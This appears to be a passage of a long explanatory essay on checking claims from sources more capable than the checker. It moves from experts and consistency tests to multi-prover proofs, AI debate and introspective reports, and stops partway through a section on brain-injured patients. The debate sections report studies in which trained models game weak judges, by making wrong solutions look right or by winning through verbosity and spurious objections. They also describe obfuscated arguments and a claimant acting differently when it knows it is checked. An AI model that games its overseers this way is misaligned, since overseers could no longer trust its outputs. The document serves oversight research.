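Suppose the villagers in Wells's story had tested Nunez on the footpaths and found him right 98 per cent of the time. They now ask him whether a distant ledge has a tree on it. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that whatever he uses on the footpaths also works at that distance, and that otherwise he will be guessing and right half the time. They should then be about 79 per cent confident in his answer (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5).

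If they keep testing him on the footpaths and he never makes another mistake, r rises towards 1, but their credence can't rise above 0.80. To go higher, they need evidence that raises t. Another success on the footpaths won't raise t, because it is just as likely whether or not his power extends to the cliffs.

They could test him on walkers at 50 paces, then 200, then 800. If his accuracy hardly falls, his power probably doesn't stop just beyond the last distance they tried. If that result raised t to 0.9, their credence would rise to about 0.93. Knowing how the power works would help even more, since anyone who understands light knows that light crosses a valley as easily as a meadow.

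The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a real example. Grundmann describes him as able to grasp the solutions to many complex problems without having proofs. Other mathematicians proved many of his results, which gave them reason to take the unproved ones seriously. But he was less reliable about prime numbers. G. H. Hardy, the mathematician who brought him to Cambridge, found that some of his claims about them were wrong.

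Experts can also be wrong about questions in their own field. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) argues that a person's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is, which her general expertise doesn't guarantee. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that an expert who moves into a new field needs a good sense of whom to defer to, as well as relevant skills and evidence. A statistician might analyse a medical trial perfectly and still misjudge it because she doesn't know which earlier trials doctors no longer believe.

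A claimant's accuracy on checked questions is much weaker evidence about its unchecked answers if it knows which answers somebody will check. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so the test results were a poor guide to what the cars emitted on the road. Whether or not it is honest, a claimant that wants people to believe its unchecked answers has good reason to be careful with the checked ones, so even a perfect record on those is hardly any evidence that it is honest elsewhere.

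The checker can respond by hiding which answers she will check. She asks 100 questions, waits for all the answers, then picks 20 at random to investigate. If the claimant has given 10 false answers, she has about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. But this works only if she could have investigated any of the 100. If nobody can check 30 of them, and the claimant knows which 30, he can confine his false answers to those 30. Questions like the one about the eclipse are useful because a claimant may not know which of them will become checkable.

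### The guru and his followers

A layperson who can't assess an expert's record may look at how many other experts agree with him. Goldman warns against simply counting them. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru is fairly reliable, so is each follower. But someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers.

Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. The weight of a second witness's agreement is the chance that he would agree with the first if the claim is true, divided by the chance that he would agree if it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so his ratio is 1 and his agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, if he is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false.

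Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) and three witnesses support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the witnesses are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27 and the probability rises to 75 per cent. If they all copied one source, they multiply the odds by only 3 and the probability rises to 25 per cent, as it would with 300 such witnesses.

Partial copying also makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose two witnesses, when judging for themselves, each support a claim 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false, but the second copies the first half the time. Once the first has supported the claim, the second will support it 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 60 per cent if it is false. His support therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.33. Together, the two witnesses multiply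 the odds by 4, whereas two independent witnesses would multiply them by 9.

A witness who has listened to the guru can still add evidence by agreeing with him, if the witness would have noticed a mistake. Goldman gives the example of a colleague who hears the first expert's reasons, looks for problems the expert never considered, and agrees only after answering them. A small group of such independent experts can outweigh a large group of followers, but Goldman wouldn't assume independence without evidence, because people in one field often learn from the same teachers.

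A thousand mystics in one religious order may agree about what God is like, but they would probably agree whether or not they were right, because they have read the same books and their community rejects reports that contradict its doctrine. Agreement between traditions that had never been in contact would be better evidence, provided it concerned something specific. But all human beings have similar brains. If a brain on DMT, or after a long fast, tends to produce certain images, people on different continents will report them even if nothing outside the brain corresponds to them, just as Roxanne's two petrol gauges agree because they are wired to the same float.

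A good record can lead others to adopt its holder's opinions, so their agreement is no longer independent. Huang simulated a community of scientists who each toss the same coin once a round, predict the result, and estimate how often the coin lands heads. Everyone can see everyone else's prediction score. In one version the scientists rely only on their own tosses, while in the other they also move towards the opinions of those with the best records. Over 600 runs, the scientists who consulted each other were less accurate on average, and their standing in the community was a much poorer guide to their accuracy.

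The early leaders are often just lucky. Others adopt their opinions before the luck evens out, and soon everyone's opinions are so similar that no one can tell them apart by their records. When the scientists waited 50 rounds before consulting anyone, accuracy improved greatly. Huang discusses a similar model by other researchers in which agents learn more slowly whom to consult, and it gives much more optimistic results. Her simulation therefore shows how public records can mislead a community, but not how often they do.

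### Polling copies of one model

Asking a language model the same question many times is much like polling the guru's followers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a check of this kind. The model first answers with its randomness setting at zero, then answers several more times with the randomness turned up. If at least half of the later answers agree with the first, the first stands; otherwise the model declines to answer. The instructions for comparing the answers are to ignore whether they are factually correct.

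Asking a model the same question several times can catch guesses, because a model that makes up a name will often make up a different one next time. But if it has learned a common misconception, it will keep repeating it. If a model's answers express a misconception in one out of ten cases where they all agree, the checker can't be more than 90 per cent confident in such an answer, however many samples she collects.

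*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) compares the answers of different models. This should help when the models make different mistakes, but developers train them on overlapping text, so they may have learned the same misconception.

A checker can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap by testing them on questions whose answers she knows. Suppose the second model agrees with the first on 90 per cent of the questions the first gets right, and repeats its mistake on 30 per cent of those it gets wrong. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3. To apply this figure to questions she can't check, she has to assume that the models share mistakes at about the same rate there.

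### Catching errors without knowing the answers

Repeated sampling tests whether a claimant is consistent. Other consistency tests can expose mistakes in answers the checker could not have worked out herself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed them for evaluating models that outperform people. Software testers already used the general idea, which they call metamorphic testing.

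Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of these forecasts is wrong. Anyone can see this before the tournament starts, without knowing anything about the players, although they can't tell which forecast is wrong. In general, the checker looks for questions whose correct answers must be related in a certain way, whatever those answers are, and sees whether the claimant's answers are related in that way.

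Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating shouldn't change either. The team generated 200,000 such positions and compared the ratings of rotated and mirrored versions. The ratings differed by more than 0.5 for about 180 positions (0.09 per cent).

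The rating also shouldn't change much when a player makes the best move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela rated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent but recommended a blunder that gave White an opportunity for checkmate. After that move, it rated Black's chance at zero.

A beginner could spot these contradictions but would still lose to Leela every time. They prove that particular ratings were wrong, not that the program is bad at chess. They are also hard to eliminate. Increasing the number of possibilities Leela searched by a factor of eight reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for positions that would produce contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

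The language models of the time were much less consistent. GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if he had committed *more* crimes.

Later researchers have tried many other rules. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities satisfy the axioms of probability, which require, for example, that the chance of rain and the chance of no rain add up to 1. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) measures a model's credibility by its consistency across contexts.

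Breaking a rule proves a mistake only if the rule is correct. *LogicTrack* (2026) includes instructions for a checker that looks for conflicts between a step of reasoning and its context. In one example, the context says that a dog is round and a cat is green, and the step says that we don't know if the cat is round. The instructions label the step inconsistent because it brings in something the context doesn't mention. But the step doesn't contradict the context, so a checker that followed this example could reject sound reasoning.

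Passing a consistency test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) asks a model for reasons assuming a claim is true, then assuming it is false. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model with high confidence in the correct answer will name Canberra both times, while an uncertain one may hedge. But a model with high confidence in Sydney would be just as consistent.

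*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. A model can satisfy this rule by calling both answers false. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance will pass the World Cup test. The villagers in Wells's story could have talked about their imaginary roof of rock for years without contradicting themselves.

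If a rule is valid, a claimant who is always right will always pass, so the check is complete. It isn't sound, because consistent false claims can also pass. A checker can make that harder by using many rules and not announcing them beforehand. If the rules were known, a developer could train a model to satisfy them without making it any more accurate.

### Does it take an expert to find an expert?

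Levy (2024), in the *Erkenntnis* article *No Trespassing!*, argues that laypeople can't use Goldman's five sources in the cases where they most need them. He accepts that the sources are genuine signs of expertise and that people use them all the time. But he objects that applying them well takes expertise, an argument that recalls Socrates's about the doctor.

Goldman tells the layperson weighing agreement among experts to discount those who merely follow others, but scientists have to rely on each other. A biologist trusts the theory of evolution partly on other people's authority, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. To judge whether critics of climate science are right to dismiss the consensus as groupthink, the layperson would need to know how much reliance on colleagues is healthy in that field, and Levy thinks only an insider could tell her.

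Records can be just as hard to interpret. A mechanic whose new brake pads work well has shown that he can fit them, but the car may not have needed them. During the pandemic, experts disagreed about whether lockdowns did more good than harm, and they still disagree about the results, so nobody can use those results to judge which experts were right. Interests and credentials don't settle such disputes either. Climate scientists compete for grants, as their critics point out, and campaigns to cast doubt on established science have recruited people with excellent credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

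Levy compares the layperson to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement on questions outside his own field. He argues that if trained scientists are unreliable when they do that, laypeople can hardly do better. He concludes that the five sources only help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will trust their graduates, while someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust the people it endorses, and checking credentials more carefully won't improve her beliefs.

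Grundmann's account suggests a reply to Levy. He thinks that because science selects its members through training, open competition and criticism, laypeople can treat scientists as at least minimally expert and follow the consensus among them. This is good advice for someone who trusts science, but it doesn't answer Levy, because a person who believes that journals shut out dissenters will reject this account of how science selects its members. Grundmann adds that laypeople should withdraw their trust if they discover, perhaps from journalists, that science has stopped working properly, but if they rely on journalists for this, they have to know which ones to trust.

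Goldman's eclipse example is a better reply. Levy accepts that some records are easy to read, but says that disputes with such records don't last because people use the records to settle them. That may be true of old public controversies, but not of a new claimant whose power nobody has tested. Joy Milne had no record to consult until researchers gave her the T-shirts. Afterwards, anyone who trusted the researchers to have run the test honestly could compare her answers with the diagnoses.

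Levy's objection is strongest when the layperson has to estimate t. She can see for herself that an astronomer is right about eclipses, but she would need to know some astronomy to tell whether this bears on what he says about the age of the universe, because that depends on how the two calculations are related. If she could check any of his answers with some effort, she can avoid the problem by choosing which to check at random. She can also look for contradictions using facts she already knows, such as that the winner of the World Cup must get through the group stage. Neither method would have told her whether to support a lockdown, since she had no way to check any of the experts' answers about its overall effects, and both sides could have been consistent.

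## Questioning two claimants against each other

The layperson who heard experts disagree about lockdowns could only watch them argue. A checker who sets the conditions can question two claimants separately, so that they have to keep their stories consistent, or make them argue under rules that lead to a point he can check himself.

### Two suspects in separate rooms

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders swear that they saw her with a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other says an oak. Daniel hadn't been in the garden and didn't know the right answer. A single liar could have invented an oak and stuck to it, but two liars have to agree on their answers beforehand, and they can do that only for the questions they foresee.

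Computer scientists study the same situation with a weak checker and two very powerful claimants. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) explains that the claimants may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk once the questioning begins. *Quantum space, ground space traversal, and how to embed multi-prover interactive proofs* (2022) describes a simple test of this kind. The claimants say they have a solution to a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no choices and many rules, each of which involves three of the choices. The checker picks a rule at random, asks one claimant for the three choices it involves, and asks the other for one of those three. The checker accepts the claim if the three choices obey the rule and the single answer matches.

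Suppose the puzzle has 100 rules and no solution. The second claimant doesn't know which rule the checker has picked, so she can do no better than answer from a list that the two agreed on beforehand. That list must break at least one rule. If the checker picks that rule, the first claimant has to depart from the list to obey it, and the checker has at least a one in three chance of having asked the second claimant about the choice he changed. Each round therefore has at least a 1 in 300 chance of catching them, and 900 rounds catch them about 95 per cent of the time. A single claimant who heard both questions would give matching answers.

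The checker never reads the whole solution, which matters when the solution is too long to read. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a weak checker with two separated claimants can verify exactly the problems in a class called NEXP. This result is usually written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs. Solutions to NEXP problems can be exponentially long, so writing one down could take longer than the age of the universe. With one claimant, the checker can verify only problems in PSPACE, the class in Shamir's theorem, which most computer scientists believe is smaller than NEXP. The simple test above would be useless for such long solutions, because the checker would almost never pick the broken rule. In the proof, the claimants therefore encode their solution so that any error affects a large share of the possible questions.

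According to *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), the checker's extra power comes entirely from the claimants' inability to communicate, and small leaks can destroy that power. Claimants who share entangled quantum particles can't use them to send messages, but they can coordinate their answers well enough to cheat some protocols. *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (2012) gives a protocol that they can't cheat. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) considers claimants who can coordinate their answers in any way that doesn't send a message. With two such claimants answering one question each, the checker can verify only claims in PSPACE, the same as with a single claimant.

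A thick wall is usually enough to keep two people from conferring. Two copies of a language model need separate conversations and no shared memory, though they may still share everything they learned in training. The checker can't assume that a wall prevents communication between people who claim to be telepathic. Similarly, if two people on DMT in different rooms consulted the same being, it could pass information between them, and the checker would need to rule that out.

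Questioning the claimants separately also does little if the checker tests only whether they agree, since people who share a mistake will agree in separate rooms too. In the logic puzzle, the checker knows the rules and tests the three choices against them. Otherwise, the claimants could pass with any list they had both memorised.

### Letting them argue

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having the two claimants hear each other and compete, as a way for people to train AI systems that know more than their trainers. Two equally strong systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a weaker judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to look for the weakest step in its opponent's argument, and the judge then needs to examine only that step. The proposal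 depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said would have to be tested separately in each setting.

In one of their examples, Alice says there are 173 primes from 1 to 1,024. There are really 172, but the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single small number is prime.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 98 up to 512 and 75 above it. The judge confirms that these add up to 173.
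2. Bob, who can count primes as well as she can, says that the 98 is wrong.
3. Alice splits that range too, into 55 primes up to 256 and 43 above it. Bob disputes the 55.
4. They go on like this. Alice's two numbers must always add up to the one she is defending, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which.
5. After ten halvings they are arguing about the number 91, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and Bob wins.

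If Alice had said 172, she could have given the right count every time, and Bob would have lost whichever half he attacked. Doubling the range would add only one more step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a similar general result. For any problem of size *n* that an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about log *n* steps.

Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate with optimal play. A single claimant can already convince such a judge of the answers to these problems through the sum-check protocol, but someone must first turn the problem into a formula. A debate only requires that the claim break into parts people can argue about. For example, a programmer could defend a long piece of code until the dispute came down to which version of a library was installed.

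But optimal play is a large assumption. It means each side always finds the best statement available, no matter how much computation that takes. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest having the same model play both sides, which makes them equally strong.

Barnes and Christiano added a form of separate questioning in *Debate update*. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. A debater who planned to reinterpret a vague phrase when it became convenient will probably contradict its copy. This addition raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, as separating the claimants does.

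### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob beat Alice because he could tell at every stage which half contained the mistake. Now suppose Alice says that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, is prime. Bob can run a quick test that proves it isn't. Alice replies that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which, because if he could do so at every split, he could factor the number. He has to guess each time, and after many splits they will almost certainly reach a range that contains no factor, so Alice's claim about that range will be true.

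This is the obfuscated-argument problem. Barnes and Christiano encountered it while testing debates between people about physics questions, and they describe how to construct such an argument. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. She can defend each in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. If nobody knows which one is false, a judge who examines one at random will find it true 1,023 times in 1,024.

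The judge can't simply reject obfuscated arguments, because long honest arguments can look the same. In both cases one debater says every step is very probably right, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. With RSA-2048, Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof behind his test would be much easier to find than factors. But Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and those were harder to tell from honest ones. An experienced physicist may distrust an approach because it feels messy, but that feeling comes from years of solving problems, and she can't break it into steps for a judge.

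They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments small enough for the debaters to search thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, which is much less than the theorem seemed to guarantee.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by no longer asking Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim the judge can settle. Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one, in proportion to the size of Bob's error.

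Suppose Alice's argument has four parts, all of which must be true for it to hold, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each part a probability of 75 per cent and says that the whole argument fails. Alice picks a part and says that 75 per cent is too low. Three times in four the part is true and she gains 0.25, but one time in four it is false and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she always said "too high". Because she can't find the flaw herself, she can't expect to gain by challenging Bob's probabilities, so his verdict on the whole argument stands.

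Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general, using a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's. An honest Alice can also beat any Bob, but only if she can correctly answer every question her argument breaks down into and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about each part add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

If 40 out of 60 studies support the claim that a drug works, at least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of losing the majority is therefore at most 4 per cent. But in a proof with 1,000 essential steps, a 1 per cent doubt about each step is compatible with certainty that the proof contains a mistake somewhere. Bob can therefore defeat a correct proof of this kind by slightly doubting every step, unless Alice finds a more robust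 argument for the same conclusion.

The protocol stays sound but is no longer complete for delicate arguments. This is sensible when accepting a false claim would be dangerous, but the protocol can't confirm everything a strong claimant knows. It also suits only arguments with a few parts at each stage, because each extra part multiplies the bound on Bob's work by about eight. The original preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

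### A missing text or a missing ability

Irving and colleagues couldn't easily test debaters who reasoned much better than the judge, so they used debaters who could see more than the judge. Their judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time.

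Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weaker and more mixed effects when the judge could see all the material. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage in the passage experiments shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of it came from debaters quoting useful lines. A judge who lacked only the text could have solved his problem by reading it. Only a lack of ability resembles a difference in powers, because the judge may then have all the material and still not know who is right.

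Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The strong model answered programming problems or abstract grid puzzles, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with letting the strong model defend its answer without a critic. Their score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In one of the three pairs that improved, the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5 per cent.

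The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Most of the benefit came from a single criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a checker who wanted to apply one would also need questions with known answers to find out whether her critic is better than her judge.

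People who judge debates can gain from them too, though not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. After judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer, assigned the wrong one half the time, produced no improvement. Accuracy for groups of judges, with votes weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent after debate.

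Guessing would score 50 per cent, so an individual judge ended up only slightly better than chance. Although nobody hid a text, these people mainly lacked facts they could have looked up, so the experiment is weaker evidence about judges who lack ability. The results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that fall could be due to chance.

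A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Only one side used these techniques at a time, and the effects might partly cancel if both did.

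A system trained with rewards for winning will learn whatever persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model submitted solutions without a critic, it learned to make wrong ones look right, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. When a copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 without it and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

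This is good evidence about a gap in ability, since the judge saw the whole problem and the submitted solution. But in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. They contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, whose critics learned to win with spurious objections even as the solutions became more accurate.

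Other work suggests that very weak judges may do better when advisers collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' scores by 6.3 points on average but lowered stronger judges' scores by about 3 points, in an analysis of one pair of advisers. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, summarised by Elasky and colleagues, compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in strength, but success fell in all four games as the gap widened.

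### Shared mistakes and hidden coins

Bob can expose an error only if he knows of it or suspects it. Two philosophers from Wells's valley could debate the thickness of the rock roof without either thinking to deny that the roof exists. The judge looks only at what they dispute, so he wouldn't notice that neither had questioned it. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob both accept three statements about abstract algebra but disagree about whether a fourth follows. A judge who doesn't understand the terms may still be able to see that the fourth follows. But if one of the first three is false and both debaters believe it, neither will tell him about the error.

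It is hard to find two debaters that are both equally strong and independent of each other. Carro et al. and Kenton et al. each used a single model for both sides, which gives the debaters the same blind spots. Two different models might not share blind spots, but one might be strong enough to tell lies the other couldn't refute.

Even when debaters are independent and equally strong, the judge needs some evidence to check their claims against. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. They also tried a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge one pixel, which they can't fake. The pixels give the judge something to go on besides the players' claims, and in informal play Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie.

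If Nunez and another sighted man had argued in front of the blind villagers about whether the sunset was red, they could have questioned each other at length, but settling the matter would still have required looking, which the villagers could not do. Listeners face the same problem when two mystics disagree about whether the presence they felt was loving or angry, unless something follows that other people can observe. When someone reports a pain of her own, even her opponent can't observe it.

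## Checking what people and animals convey about their own minds

Victor could check Peggy's claim that he had swapped the balls because he had done the swapping. A doctor who asks a patient how much her knee hurts doesn't already know the answer. The patient is making a self-access claim, one about her own inner state, and a wince or a brain scan can help the doctor check it only if somebody has already shown that the sign goes with pain.

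### Thought without images

Early experimental psychologists hoped that training would make introspective reports trustworthy. Wilhelm Wundt reputedly refused data from anyone who had performed fewer than 10,000 introspections in the laboratory (Schwitzgebel, 2004, *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*). His student Edward Titchener wrote a training manual of about 1,600 pages.

Most of these psychologists believed that thoughts consist of images, including imagined sounds and bodily feelings. In 1901 two researchers at Würzburg, Mayer and Orth, ran an experiment that seemed to show otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, the four subjects, who included Mayer and Orth, heard a word, replied with another, and then reported everything that had passed through their minds in between. When Mayer heard "metre", he had an experience that he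 could not describe as an image or an act of will, and then he said "trochee". Their colleagues at Würzburg soon reported many such experiences.

Wundt objected that the subjects were describing experiences that were already over. Titchener thought they were badly trained and had confused their experience with what it was about, a mistake he called the "stimulus error". In his view, you make this mistake if you look at a rectangular table from one end and say that you experience a rectangle, because the shape you really experience is a trapezium. When he and his students did similar experiments, they found no imageless thoughts, only the fleeting images and faint muscular sensations that his theory predicted.

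Each laboratory got the results its director expected, and neither could use them to persuade the other. Titchener expected badly trained observers to report imageless thoughts whether or not such thoughts exist. The Würzburg psychologists could reply that his training taught people to find sensations even when there were none. Each side therefore saw the other's reports as almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Nobody could propose an outside measurement that would show whether Mayer's thought contained an image. In 1913 John Watson used the dispute as his main example when he urged psychologists to give up introspection and study behaviour.

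*Imageless Thought* (2006) mentions the psychologist Russell Hurlburt's argument that subjects in both camps described much the same elusive experiences, and that their professors were disagreeing about what to call them. People may also think in different ways. Titchener had unusually vivid imagery, and even pictured the concept of meaning, as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark. If his Würzburg rivals thought differently, both sides could have described their own thinking correctly and been wrong to assume that everyone else's was the same.

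Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments and asks what they were experiencing just before the beep. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, use results from this method to defend a modern version of the Würzburg claim. In a sample of 30 students that Heavey and Hurlburt published the same year, participants reported a thought with no words or images at about a fifth of the beeps. The method deals with Wundt's complaint about memory fairly well, but it doesn't supply the missing measurement.

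### A tone that nobody played

One exercise in Titchener's manual did have a checkable answer. When two pure tones of 1,584 and 1,980 cycles per second sound together, some listeners also hear a third, much lower tone. On the standard view, the ear produces this tone at the difference between the two frequencies, here 396 cycles per second. The teacher plays several comparison tones and asks the student which is closest to the one she says she hears. A student who doesn't hear a third tone has to guess, unless she has been told the two frequencies and can subtract them.

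In this case, a fact about the equipment determines what a truthful listener should say. Most inner states have no such fact, so researchers look for a public correlate, an outwardly measurable sign that varies with a reported inner state. They have to show that the sign appears when people report the state and is absent when they don't. They also have to rule out that people could produce the sign without being in the state, either by faking it or through an automatic reaction. Three groups of people whose claims once seemed impossible to check illustrate this method.

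### Signals from inside a dream

Lucid dreamers say they sometimes know during a dream that they are dreaming. A sceptic could reply that they had briefly woken up, or had made up the awareness afterwards. A report given in the morning can't rule out either possibility, because it isn't reliable evidence of when the awareness occurred.

During rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, the body paralyses most muscles but not those that move the eyes. Stephen LaBerge and his colleagues at Stanford therefore asked people to signal as soon as they realised they were dreaming, by moving their dreamed eyes or clenching their dreamed fists in an agreed pattern. *Lucid Dreaming* (2017), a reposted article from LaBerge's group, describes their 1981 report of success with five people. The dreamers said they had signalled in 30 dreams. A judge who didn't know when the reported signals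 had occurred looked for them in the sleep recordings and picked out the right half-minute in 24 cases. All the signals occurred during clear REM sleep.

An agreed signal can show only that the dreamer remembers the agreement. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) asked dreamers questions they couldn't have prepared for. Four laboratories tested 36 people, asking the questions through speech, flashing lights or touch. In one nap, a 19-year-old signalled that he was lucid, and an experimenter asked him what 8 minus 6 was. Within three seconds, he moved his eyes left and right twice to answer two. She asked again, and he gave the same answer.

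The laboratories made 158 such attempts after a dreamer had signalled lucidity:

| Response | Share of the 158 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Correct | 18.4% (29 answers) |
| Unclear to the raters | 17.7% |
| Wrong | 3.2% (5 answers) |

Of the 34 clear answers, 29 were right. Even if every question had been yes-or-no, someone guessing would do at least that well only about once in 52,000 tries. In 379 attempts during ordinary REM sleep, with no sign of lucidity, the experimenters got one correct answer and one wrong one, so random twitches don't explain the successes.

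The 29 answers came from only six people, so most would-be lucid dreamers failed this test. The six may also not have been fully asleep. Three outside experts agreed that the sleeper was in REM sleep for 26 of the 29 answers, but Konkoly and colleagues acknowledge that parts of a brain might be awake while others sleep.

Experimenters can also use the recordings to correct the dreamers' reports. Some dreamers woke up and described a different sum from the one they had been given, or a different answer from the one they had signalled. One German dreamer correctly answered 4 to "4 minus 0", then insisted that the question had been "4 plus 0". The experimenters could catch this mistake only because they had a record of the question.

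None of this confirms what a dream looks like, but a later experiment gets a little closer. People's eyes move smoothly when they watch a moving object, but in small jumps when they only imagine one, even if they try to smooth the movement. LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018) asked lucid dreamers to watch their own dreamed thumb trace a circle, and their eyes moved smoothly. This smooth movement would be very hard to fake, and it fits the common report that a dream looks more like seeing than like imagining.

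### Answering with tennis

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes but never respond to anyone. Doctors used to conclude that these patients were unaware, although a patient who is aware but can't move would look the same.

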